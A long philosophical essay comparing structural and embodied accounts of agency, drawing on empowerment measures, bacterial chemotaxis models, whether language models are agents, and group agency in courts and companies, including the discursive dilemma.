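Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses a version of empowerment that measures effects on a chosen outside variable and counts only the sequences of actions that a system has the resources to carry out. In a small simulated world, a system with one available action had an empowerment of 0 bits, as it should. The calculation gave 1 bit for a system that followed an outside schedule, but only when the analyst wrongly treated the schedule as the system's choice. When Tsiokos gave the agents more skill,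 their median empowerment rose from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

Empowerment measures what a system could bring about, regardless of what it does. The mouse's empowerment is 0.19 bits on both the ordinary ice and the treacherous ice, where the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. This is true even if the mouse never adapts and keeps missing the cheese. Reversing the heater also leaves the thermostat's empowerment over one step unchanged, because "on" and "off" still lead to different temperatures.

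It also leaves out whose purposes the control serves. A hospital robot's motors have the same influence on what its camera sees whether its own planner, a nurse with a remote control or a thief steers it. The strong reading of causal efficacy distinguishes these cases because it requires the system to have control of its own.

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, come closer to this requirement by tracing the causes of actions. They evolved simulated creatures for 30,000 generations to catch or avoid falling blocks, each with a brain of at most eight on-off units. For each movement, they calculated how strongly the preceding states of the sensors and internal units had caused it. Creatures with one sensor instead of two had to rely more on memory, and internal units accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of their movements. This main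 comparison used only the 11 of 50 one-sensor populations that became good at the task. Results were mixed for a harder task with two sensors, where more units contributed to each movement but the internal causes were weaker.

On this measure, a robot that obeyed a remote control would presumably score low, because signals from its receiver would cause its movements. But a movement can have an internal cause without having a purpose. For example, a robot could turn whenever its built-in clock struck, without having any reason to turn.

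None of these results provides the condition of prescriptive coherence. In the work of Richens and colleagues, agents receive their goals from whoever is questioning them. In Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the observer supplies the norms, and only the beliefs have to be consistent over time. Empowerment involves no goals. So far the mathematics connects modelling with control, but self-binding to rules needs a separate argument.

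### Whether agency depends on the frame

The verdict on the scheduled system changed when Tsiokos changed what counted as an action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They start from a definition used in biology and philosophy, which says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to them. In their view, checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

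Identifying an agent requires drawing a boundary between it and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The source of an action depends on which variables a causal model contains, as in the example of the man whose sprinkler has broken.

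Goals are harder, because any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" could have the goal of doing so. A goal under which all outcomes are equally good fits every behaviour. We therefore need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's test of whether ascribing them is useful. Adaptation also needs a baseline. A system that follows the rule "heat when cold" adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if we treat the rule as a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input.

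Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They are probably right that these choices are unavoidable, but they also call them arbitrary, which is a stronger claim and doesn't follow. A train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Likewise, the thermostat adapts to the temperature of the room but not to the wiring of the heater, so whether it adapts is a matter of fact once the kind of change is specified.

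Some frames are also mistaken. The analyst who treated an outside schedule as the system's own action got 1 bit where the right answer was 0, and further experiments would have revealed the error. Experiments can also narrow down a system's goals. If a fence blocks the rock's path down, the rock doesn't go round it, whereas a mouse that wants cheese will. Counting only goals for which a system adapts is itself a choice, but it is a choice about what the word "goal" means, which any definition has to make, and it doesn't affect whether the rock goes round the fence.

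Frame-dependence therefore doesn't defeat a realist structural definition, but a realist should specify the frame in each claim. The claim should be that a system with a stated boundary, described by stated variables, adapts to specified changes and corrects its breaches of specified rules, rather than just "this controller is an agent". Two people who disagree can then check whether they are describing the same system or different ones, such as the thermostat with and without its designers.

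A realist has to give up the idea of a single list of agents that holds under every description. This matters most for boundaries, since a description that divides the world in a strange way may pick out strange agents. (Whether the causes in a coarse description are real is a separate question.) Defenders of the embodied view think they can avoid this dependence on description, at least for organisms, because a living cell builds its own membrane and so has a boundary that doesn't depend on an observer.

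## Living systems and the embodied account of agency

A bacterium builds its own membrane and repairs it throughout its life. Its own chemistry seems to separate it from the water around it, whereas anyone who describes a thermostat has to decide whether the heater and the designers belong to the system. Defenders of the embodied account think agency starts with this self-made boundary, so they don't count a machine that people build, repair and switch on as an agent, however well it models and controls its surroundings.

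### How much of a body an agent needs

Philosophers and roboticists use "embodied" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that an agent needs sensors to take in information and effectors to act on the world. This claim is compatible with a structural definition of agency, and even a thermostat meets the requirement.

A more demanding claim is that an agent needs a sense of its own body, so that it can tell its own movements from movements around it. A robot could have this sense too, for instance by comparing where it predicts its arm will be with what its camera shows. A bacterium apparently lacks it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point out in *Defining Agency* that a bacterium swimming through sugar has no access to its own movement through space, and registers only a single intensity that rises and falls. So anyone who treats bacteria as clear cases of agents can't also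 require agents to have a sense of their own bodies.

The strongest claim is that an agent must be alive, and so at risk of ceasing to exist if it does the wrong things. Some theorists restrict agency to systems with a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose 2009 paper gives an unusually precise version of the embodied account, make the slightly weaker claim that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In their view, an agent needs an organisation that keeps itself going, and metabolism is the best-understood example.

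### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues start from the idea, common to most definitions, that an agent does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. They turn this into three conditions, called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. Gas in a canister does not do this, because only the canister holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer form one "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think people call a robot one agent only because its parts are bolted together and it does something its designers find useful. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that people accord an identity to an artefact, whereas an organism owns its identity.

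They support this with a regress argument. If an agent existed only because an observer drew a boundary round it, the observer would also have to be an agent, and would need a second observer, and so on without end. This shows only that at least one agent must have a boundary that doesn't come from another agent. A single organism with its own boundary would stop the regress, and it could then draw boundaries round any number of robots.

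By their own test, which does not mention observers, a set of processes forms an individual if each process depends on at least one other in the set, makes at least one other possible, and would run down if isolated from the rest. In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes close together, and the enzymes help make new membrane. Sugar in the water is not part of the cell, because the cell depends on the sugar but the sugar doesn't depend on the cell.

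Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues reject two obvious ways of defining this. If the source is whatever supplies the energy, then a gliding bird does nothing, because the wind carries it. If the source is whatever best predicts what happens next, statistics will hardly distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, since gravity and air resistance govern nearly all of both descents. They settle for a weaker idea, modulation. Let $S$ be the state of the agent, $E$ the state of its environment, and $Q$ the conditions that determine how each affects the other. Then

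$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\;\; p\subset Q$$

In the first two equations, agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. The third holds only for a limited time $T$, during which the agent's state changes some of the conditions, $p$. The diver's leg muscles do this at the cliff edge by moving the body from standing on rock into free fall. Gravity causes the fall, but the dive is still the diver's action. Ferrero's sailor, who lets the wind fill the sails and only corrects the course, also counts as acting for the same reason.

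Normativity requires the system to regulate these exchanges by a norm that it could fail to meet and that comes from the system itself. The tremors of Parkinson's disease start in the person's own body, but they are not directed at anything, so they are not actions. In a living thing, the most basic norm comes from what enactivists call precariousness. A living thing's parts constantly break down, so it has to keep doing certain things to exist, and whatever helps it do them is good for it.

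Meeting a norm isn't enough for agency without asymmetry. When water passes through a cell's membrane by osmosis, the result may be good for the cell, but the cell has done nothing to bring it about. A kitten warmed by its mother also gets what it needs, but it is the mother who acts.

### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The standard example of an agent on this account is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating filaments called flagella. When they turn anticlockwise, the cell "runs" in a roughly straight line. When they turn clockwise, it "tumbles" and turns to face a more or less random direction. The cell compares the current sugar concentration with that of a moment ago. If the concentration is rising, it keeps running. Otherwise, it tumbles and tries another direction.

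The cell can move towards sugar without locating it, because its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away. Suppose that a run towards the sugar lasts two seconds on average and a run away from it lasts one. If the cell starts equally many runs each way, it swims twice as far towards the sugar as away from it, so a third of the distance it swims is net progress. The cell then absorbs sugar through its membrane, and its metabolism uses the sugar to replace decaying parts of the membrane and of the metabolism itself.

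This sequence meets all three embodied conditions. The membrane and the metabolism produce each other, which makes the cell an individual. Sugar is good for the cell because the network would run down without it. And the cell changes how much sugar it encounters by changing how its flagella turn.

However, the norm and the swimming may be less closely connected than this suggests. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) recounts experiments that Julius Adler published in 1969 on chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals. Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest and ignores some that it digests well. Biologists concluded that receptors on the cell's surface control the swimming. Metabolism builds these receptors, but on this view it does not influence them from moment to moment.

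This is evidence for a structural account, because a cell that swims toward a useless chemical has an internal state that is in error, and so has epistemic access on the weak reading. It fits the embodied account less well, because if metabolism sets the norm and a separate mechanism does the swimming, the cell isn't clearly regulating itself by its own norm. Barandiaran and colleagues' clear case is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to treat reflexes and other mechanisms that benefit an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

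Later evidence partly supports the embodied account. According to Egbert and colleagues, indigestible versions of attractive chemicals do not attract the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, and if researchers stop it from digesting one chemical, it is no longer attracted to that chemical but still responds to others. Even in *E. coli*, movement towards oxygen depends on metabolism. Researchers have also seen *E. coli* swim towards glycerol, which it digests, at concentrations similar to those at which Adler found no attraction. So metabolism guides much of the swimming in *A. brasilense* and some of it in *E. coli*. If the embodied conditions require this guidance, two bacteria that are equally alive could differ in how clearly they are agents, which is odd for a view that makes life sufficient for agency.

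### A simulated cell without sensors

Egbert and colleagues built a simulation to find out how much a metabolism could do without sensors. Each simulated cell contains a catalyst that turns a source of energy and a source of material into more catalyst. The catalyst also decays, so a cell without food loses it. More catalyst makes a cell more likely to tumble, which is the catalyst's only effect on movement. In the basic experiment, the researchers spaced 100 cells evenly over a square world 200 units wide, with food concentrated around one point.

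Well-fed cells made so much catalyst that they tumbled almost continuously and stayed in place. Hungry cells ran and wandered at random until they reached food. Over ten trials, the cells gathered around the food, although none of them could compare concentrations.

The other experiments changed what was in the water. When a second kind of food was available everywhere, the cells stopped gathering around the first because they were already well fed. When a chemical made one of two food sources indigestible, the cells left that source but stayed at the other. They also moved away from a poison that interfered with their metabolism. In another trial, cells ignored a food source on the right until they had passed through a strip on the left that supplied a missing ingredient. Finally, the researchers combined two crossing food gradients with a patch of poison and plotted where 5,000 cells ended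 up. The cells collected where the overall mixture suited their metabolism, although neither food was most concentrated there.

This is a good argument for the embodied account, because nobody had to program the relative weights of the two foods and the poison. All three affect the amount of catalyst, so the cell's metabolism puts them on a common scale. The delivery robot that wavered between the charger and the customer needed such a scale too, but an engineer would have had to supply it.

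But the simulation doesn't show that an agent needs a metabolism. Egbert and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and they chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the behaviour of interest. They also chose the link between catalyst and tumbling. If they had reversed it, well-fed cells would have run away from their food and starving cells would have tumbled on the spot. Nothing in the cells could have corrected this, so they would fail the reversed-heater test, as the thermostat does.

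Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found another limit in a similar model. Cells that responded only to their metabolism couldn't prolong their survival in some situations, and cells that responded only to their surroundings couldn't in others. A simple switching mechanism was enough to combine the two kinds of response. Epistemic access, meaning states that carry information about the outside world, is therefore useful even to self-maintaining systems as simple as these simulated cells.

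### Whether self-maintenance can produce norms

Whether a coffee machine is broken depends on what people want it for. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, call such norms derived and contrast them with the intrinsic norms of an organism. They use a simple mathematical model to show how intrinsic norms might arise. If $A$ is the amount of catalyst in a cell and $F$ is the concentration of food, then

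$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{F A^2}{2}-0.075\,A^3-A$$

The first term is growth, the second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay. With food at 1.4, a cell that starts with more than about 1.76 units of catalyst settles at 7.57, while a cell that starts with less dwindles to nothing. If the food stays below about 1.1, every cell dwindles, however much catalyst it starts with.

Suppose a healthy cell drifts into water where the food level is only 1.0. It enters what Barandiaran and Egbert call the precarious region, where a cell is alive but will die unless conditions change. If it gets back to food at 1.4 while it still has 3 units of catalyst, it recovers. Once it is down to 1.5 units, food at 1.4 can no longer save it, although food at 2.0 could. Because a cell can increase its food supply only so fast, it eventually reaches a terminal region from which it cannot recover.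 They define a "normative field" as the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell at each point. Behaviour follows the norm when its effects correlate with this field.

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda argues that accounts of this type make failure all-or-nothing, because their only norm is to stay in existence, whereas an animal that misses an insect has failed at something without dying. The normative field helps with this objection because it makes failure a matter of degree. Missing the insect takes the animal slightly closer to danger, so it is a small failure.

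It is harder to say why the cell *ought* to be at 7.57 units of catalyst rather than at zero. Both states are stable, and nothing in the equation ranks one above the other. A fire also goes out if it gets too cool, and nobody thinks it has failed. Defenders reply that a fire is not a network of parts that make one another, but this difference doesn't explain why continuing to exist should be a standard for the network and not for the fire. A better answer is that a cell detects some shortages and acts to correct them, which a fire doesn't do. But this answer bases the norm on how the system corrects itself, as the structural definition does.

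Many norms also have nothing to do with staying alive. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, though they would live longer if they stayed in the sea. Ruth Millikan's evolutionary theory of norms can account for this, because it says an organism should do whatever natural selection favoured its behaviour for doing. Barandiaran and Egbert want norms to depend on how an organism works now, not on its ancestors' history. They could say that the salmon maintains its lineage rather than itself, but then the norm would be set by the lineage and not by the individual fish.

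*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a person as both a living body and a network of habits that sustains itself by acting. On this view, a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly is preserving an identity as a philosopher. Including habits extends the embodied account to manners, promises and scholarship, which the survival of the body couldn't explain.

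Smoking is a self-sustaining habit too, since each cigarette strengthens the craving for the next. If habits set norms by sustaining themselves, a smoker who skips a cigarette has failed at something, but a smoker who is trying to quit would call it a success. The defender can reply that the smoker's other habits and commitments, such as looking after a family, form a larger network that smoking threatens. That seems right, but quitting is then the smoker's own norm because it fits with the smoker's other commitments. This is very close to prescriptive coherence, and commitments can fit together in this way without a metabolism.

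### Comparing the two accounts

| | Structural account | Embodied account |
|---|---|---|
| The system's boundary | Not a condition of agency, but every claim should specify it | The system produces and maintains its own boundary |
| Epistemic access | States that carry information, can be wrong and guide conduct | No separate condition; things have meaning for a system because of its needs |
| Causal efficacy and interactional asymmetry | The outcome depends on the system's states, and the system has control of its own | The system changes how it and its surroundings affect each other |
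| Prescriptive coherence and normativity | The system corrects itself by rules and keeps them consistent, wherever they came from | The system regulates itself by norms that come from its self-maintenance |

The two accounts nearly agree about action, since neither treats having an effect as enough to count as acting. They disagree mainly about boundaries and norms, and about the related questions of whether something must be at stake for an agent and whether a simulation could be an agent.

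The embodied account has difficulty drawing boundaries around agents. A spider makes its web, the web catches the spider's food, and the web soon falls apart if the spider stops repairing it. By the test for individuality, the web therefore seems to be part of the spider. Barandiaran and colleagues list tools and the features that organisms build into their surroundings as open problems. They also admit that a modeller often chooses whether to describe an interaction as modulation. Specifying an agent therefore involves choices about description, even when the agent is alive.

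To find out whether having something at stake makes a difference, take the rule-keeping heating controller and add a fault that erases its program if the room falls below 10 °C. Now the controller will cease to function unless it does its job. It still calculates, predicts and corrects its breaches in exactly the same way, and few people would say that the fault had turned it into an agent. An embodied theorist would presumably agree, and say that a threat is not enough because the controller's parts must also produce one another. But then self-production has to make the difference, and the theorist still has to explain what it contributes to the controller's conduct. (If "at stake" means that the controller would mind being erased, the question is about consciousness.)

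A simulation raises the question of whether the agent could be the computer or the system it simulates. Barandiaran and colleagues don't rule out simulated agents in principle, since they say an ideal definition would let researchers determine whether the system in a simulation is operating as an agent. The structural account doesn't rule them out either, because a simulated chess player really does choose moves, and a simulated controller could really control a heater if someone connected it. A defender of the embodied account could still conclude that nothing real is at stake in a simulated cell, because the computer runs equally well whether the cell flourishes or its catalyst falls to zero.

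### Three verdicts

On the embodied account, a bacterium that meets all the conditions is clearly an agent. It scores lower on the structural account. It has epistemic access on the weak reading and fairly good control. When its normal signalling pathway doesn't work, *E. coli* can even fall back on something like the simulated cells' strategy of stopping where food is plentiful. It also corrects its own conduct slightly more than the thermostat does, because it changes course when falling sugar during a run shows that its present course is wrong. But a tumble doesn't change whatever led it the wrong way, and the bacterium has no rules to keep consistent. It therefore ranks above the thermostat and below the rule-keeping controller.

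Many biologists will think this is backwards, because it ranks a plastic box above a living organism. But the embodied account also has unwelcome consequences. If a bacterium is an agent, then a neutrophil, the white blood cell that chases bacteria through the body, seems to be one too, and so do many other cells. A human being would then contain an enormous number of agents. Fulda goes further and finds cellular agency in DNA repair and even in protein folding. The embodied conditions at least exclude a folding protein, because it doesn't maintain itself. A defender can reasonably reply that the remaining cells are agents only in a minimal sense, but defenders of the structural account already say the same about the controller.

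A robot that drives to a charger when its battery is low is harder to classify under the embodied account than under the structural one. By the structural criteria, it is no more an agent than a thermostat is if it only follows a light to the charger. If it learns how its wheels respond, keeps a rule about its minimum charge, and changes its schedule after breaking that rule, it is an agent of the same minimal sort as the rule-keeping controller.

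Defenders of the embodied account would normally exclude both robots because engineers built them and decided that a full battery was good. But charging and driving make each other possible, and each would stop without the other. Taken literally, the test for individuality concerns processes rather than parts, so the robot's activity seems to pass it. The robot's wheels and chips do survive when the battery is flat, so a technician can start it again next week, but laboratories also freeze bacteria and revive them years later. A better test would require the system to produce its own parts, which excludes every ordinary robot. However, this would also make it difficult to count a network of habits as an individual, as Barandiaran and colleagues want to do.

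The simulated cells of Egbert and colleagues are not agents on either account. On the embodied account, they lack individuality even inside the simulation, because the researchers assumed their membranes instead of having the cells produce them. On the structural account, they fail because they can't learn what their movements do and have no rule by which to correct themselves. A more elaborate simulation might fix both faults and so meet the structural conditions, but embodied theorists would still have to decide whether simulated self-production counts as self-production.

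### The embodied case against language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the 2009 conditions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. They first describe a view on which such systems easily count as agents, because having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. A person who reads that it will rain takes an umbrella, and a language model can make the same inference and tell someone else to take one. Barandiaran and Almendros find this view too liberal because an output isn't automatically an action. This criticism is compatible with a structural definition that requires control and self-correction.

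They then argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because people and machines maintain the model from outside. It isn't even clear whether the system is the text passing through, the fixed mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

A defender of the structural view can answer this last point by specifying the system, for example as a trained network together with its instructions, its stored notes and the tools it can use. Whether that system built itself is a separate question, since a person with an artificial heart depends on other people's engineering to stay alive and is no less an agent.

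On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that engineers choose the error measure that training reduces, that failure doesn't threaten the model, and that the model doesn't detect its own mistakes unless someone prompts it. They call its text "purpose-structured" because the model learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but they deny that the model has purposes.

The part of this argument about training depends on where the norms came from, but the hospital robot bound itself to a rule that came from outside. Self-binding depends on whether the system now uses the rule to correct itself. The claim about mistakes is directly relevant to that, but it concerns performance, and it is hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper, where Barandiaran and Almendros report that developers now often build planning and self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, so that nobody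 has to ask for them each time. Experiments would have to settle whether such checking amounts to holding oneself to a rule.

Barandiaran and Almendros's case is weakest on interactional asymmetry, as they partly acknowledge. They say a bare model only reacts to prompts and has no internal state, but its output becomes part of its next input. Engineers can also add longer memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that these additions increase asymmetry and let models "partially escape" being purely reactive. They still deny that the result is an agent, because it lacks individuality and norms of its own. Their argument therefore depends on requiring self-maintenance, and a critic who doesn't already accept that requirement has little reason to accept the conclusion.

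Suppose someone built a language-model system that earned money, used it to rent the computers it ran on, and stopped running if it failed to pay. Earning and running would each make the other possible, as with the robot and its charger. If the system also kept notes that guided its work, and revised them as it worked, the result would look something like a network of habits. An embodied theorist who accepted this system as an agent would have to give up the idea that agency requires a living body. One who rejected it would need a reason that did not also rule out human habits as a source of norms. It would not be enough to say that the system doesn't produce its own hardware, because habits don't produce a brain either.

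### What biology can establish

Biology provides good evidence about how the agents we know came into existence. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and no known animal or plant arose another way. But all known organisms share many features because they have a common ancestry, so their history alone cannot show which of those features agency requires. For example, they all contain water, but that does not show that agency requires it.

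Better evidence would come from cases in which self-maintenance changes but control does not. Intensive care is a rough example. A ventilator breathes for the patient, a tube supplies food, and nurses regulate temperature, so the body maintains itself much less than before. Yet a patient who is awake can still refuse an operation, reconsider, and hold a doctor to a promise. A defender of the embodied account can reply that the patient's cells and habits still maintain themselves. The case therefore doesn't refute the account, but it suggests that a person's agency doesn't vary with how much their body maintains itself.

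Fulda compares agency to viscosity. Physicists can describe how honey, water and milk resist flowing without mentioning their very different molecules. Fulda thinks biologists can likewise describe how an organism reaches its goals across many circumstances, using whichever means each one calls for, and then investigate separately how its chemistry makes this possible. Fulda applies the idea only to living things, and treats the goals of thermostats and guided missiles as derivative because designers chose them. But if agency resembles viscosity, studying cells can show how one material produces it, and we would have to study other materials to find out whether they do too. Companies and courts are obvious candidates, since they pursue goals and enforce rules without having living bodies of their own.

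## Companies and courts as agents without a living body

A company can keep its name, debts and policies after its founders have died and all its staff have changed. It has no body of its own, so people or machines carry out everything it does. If companies are agents, an agent does not have to be alive, although it may still need living members.

The philosopher Peter French gave an early account of corporate agency in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979). As Fourie summarises it, a corporation has an "internal decision structure", made up of an organisational flow chart and rules for making corporate decisions. This structure subordinates and combines individuals' intentions and actions, so that people can redescribe some of these as the corporation's. Suppose a bank's rules let a manager approve loans of up to £50,000 and reserve larger ones for a committee. If the manager signs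 for a £20,000 loan, the bank has decided to lend, but if the manager signs for £200,000 with the same sort of intention, the manager has broken the rules and the bank has not made a decision.

Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the most systematic later account, in their book *Group Agency* (2011) and elsewhere. They hold that some organised groups form beliefs and goals as wholes and act on them, without any mysterious group spirit. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". Most collections of people don't qualify as group agents. List excludes pedestrians on a street, and also workers on strike, who act together for a shared aim without forming an additional agent.

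A company can meet the condition of epistemic access in ways that don't depend on what any employee thinks. Its stock records may list 400 pumps when the warehouse holds 380. It will then accept an order for 390, even if no employee has an opinion about the number of pumps. The record carries information, can be wrong and guides what the company does, since a correct record would have led it to refuse the order. Prescriptive coherence is harder for a group to achieve, because its members disagree.

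### Three judges and a contract

Suppose that a court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes this case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges hold the following views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
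| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority view is not. Different pairs of judges support the two premises, and only Judge A supports both.

If the court votes on the premises and infers the verdict from them, it finds the defendant liable, even though two of its three judges think the defendant should have won. If it votes only on liability, the defendant wins, and the court is consistent as long as it makes no finding about the contract or the breach. But then it can't give reasons for its verdict, so neither the parties nor a later court can tell whether there was no contract or no breach. Pettit points out that the court could also keep the majority's verdict and reject one of the premises the majority accepted, for instance by declaring that there was a contract but no breach. But both premises won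 by two votes to one, so the court would need a further rule to choose which one to reject.

The group's conclusion can be even further from its members' views. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each claim, so if the group votes on the claims separately and follows the results, it will give up the pay rise.

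Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' views on every question risks contradicting itself, and a group that ensures its own consistency will sometimes have to override its members. Larger majorities would help, but at a price. Suppose that a group considers $k$ propositions and accepts a claim only if the share of members who support it is greater than

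$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

Fewer than $1/k$ of the members then reject any one accepted claim, so at least one member accepts them all. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. But with three propositions, more than two thirds of the members must accept a claim, so a court of three judges would have to be unanimous, and the court in the table would decide nothing.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no procedure for deciding logically connected questions can meet four demands at once. The demands are that the procedure work for any consistent views the members hold, always produce a complete and consistent set of group views, count all members equally, and settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition. Majority voting fails the demand for consistency. Deriving the verdict from majority votes on the premises fails the last demand, because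 it ignores the judges' own views on liability. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgments on that proposition.

### A rule that changes the verdict

A court with a rule of deciding by the premises is a good example of prescriptive coherence. If we removed the rule and had the judges vote directly on liability, with their opinions unchanged, the verdict would change from "liable" to "not liable", so the court is adhering to its rule. If Judges B and C tried to announce that the defendant had won, Judge A could object that the court had just accepted both premises, and the court could correct itself. It could also debate whether to keep the rule. Unlike the delivery robot, which has a fixed exchange rate between its goals, the court has a standard it can use to overrule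 its own majority.

Pettit argues that even groups whose members never agree on their reasons will eventually face the dilemma, because old decisions have consequences for new ones. Suppose a hospital board of three votes in March to keep every ward open at night. In April it votes that any ward open at night must have a doctor on duty. Each motion passes by two votes to one, with a different member against. In June the board considers whether to put a doctor on every ward at night. The member who opposed night opening and the member who opposed requiring doctors both vote no, so the board rejects what its own decisions require. To remain consistent, it must either follow its earlier decisions or openly repeal one of them.

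Members can also manipulate such a rule. Judge B believes that there was a contract but no breach, and knows that voting on the premises will make the defendant liable. If Judge B falsely votes that there was no contract, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins. Some critics conclude that members' preferences explain what groups do, so there is no need for a group agent. But the rule also helps explain the result, since Judge B lied only because it was in force. The lie is a more serious problem for the court's epistemic access, because the court now records that there was no contract when two of its three judges believe there was one. A group that depends on votes like these can be a reliable agent only if its members mostly vote sincerely.

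### Velasquez's objection

Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that corporate acts always originate in a corporation's members. As Fourie reports this view, the corporation only shapes its members' intentions and carries them out. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez adds that individual members are causally responsible for every corporate act, and that corporations have only "as if" intentions, whereas people have real ones because they have conscious minds. We ascribe intentions to a company either by analogy with a person or because somebody, such as a lawmaker, has declared that we should treat it as if it had them.

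List argues that causing a company's act, or even being part of what makes it up, is different from being the agent of that act, even though a company can't act unless somebody acts for it. A clerk who posts a court's order has not found anyone liable. List holds members responsible for a group's act only to the extent that they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the organisation. In the contract case, it is hard to name any individual who found the defendant liable, because Judges B and C disagree with the verdict and Judge A, who agrees, has no power to reach it alone.

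List answers the charge that corporate intentions are only "as if" by appealing to social science. Economists model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in the Cold War. A profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. List argues that if we can't explain what such groups do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to believe they are agents, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because we need them in physics.

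An instrumentalist can accept that social science needs to describe firms as agents without believing that firms have real beliefs. An individualist can deny that the description is necessary. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* sets out the individualist argument that anyone who knows the members' attitudes and the rule for combining them can work out everything that happens at the level of the group. This is true of the three judges, but it explains the court by its members together with their organisation, and a structural definition of agency is about organisation. Similarly, we could work out a robot's behaviour from its parts and how they fit together, but this wouldn't show that the robot had no map.

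List agrees with Velasquez that companies are almost certainly not conscious, but denies that agency requires consciousness. They therefore disagree about what an intention is, even if they agree about how companies work. Under a structural definition, the stock record of "400 pumps" is a real representation because of its role in the company, whether or not anything in the company is conscious of it.

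A weaker argument for corporate agency starts from the need to hold somebody responsible. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Treating the company as responsible would fill this gap. But as List points out, a hurricane can also do great damage for which nobody is responsible, and it isn't an agent.

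### How the US Supreme Court handles the dilemma

Real courts don't always restore consistency. According to *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, whenever the US Supreme Court has faced a discursive dilemma, lawyers have taken its judgment to be the outcome that most justices preferred. In the *Tidewater* case of 1949, for example, five justices, split between two opinions, upheld a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue people from the states in federal court, but no majority agreed on why the law was valid.

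The same draft tests whether later judges nevertheless treat the Court as having a mind of its own. It examines 14 cases in which a majority supported a legal claim but split over the reason for it. One reason appeared in the opinion that announced the judgment, and the other in a concurring opinion. The draft argues that if later judges ascribed a coherent set of beliefs to the Court, they should give the announced reason as much authority as the claim it supports. A language model, GPT-5, classified later citations as positive, negative or neutral. Later courts treated the majority's claim more favourably than the announced reason in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two. They treated the claim more favourably than the concurring opinion's reason in eleven cases, less favourably in two and equally in one.

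The median difference was only about 0.03 points in each comparison, and a joint test of both just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Later judges may also prefer claims with majority support because they follow precedent, whatever they think about group minds. Still, the results count against the idea that courts facing these dilemmas generally behave as a single rational agent would. They don't count against that idea for a court that has adopted the rule of deciding by the premises, because the Supreme Court has no such rule. On the structural definition, the Supreme Court is less coherent in these cases than such a court would be.

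### Whether groups borrow their agency

Defenders of the embodied account could accept companies as agents because companies maintain themselves. A company spends its income on wages, and the work it pays for brings in more income. By the embodied account's test for individuality, these processes might form an individual. An appointments committee that meets for one afternoon and then disbands is a better test case. It can adopt a rule, follow it against the wishes of its majority and correct its mistakes, but it does nothing to maintain itself. If the committee is an agent, agency doesn't require the agent to maintain itself.

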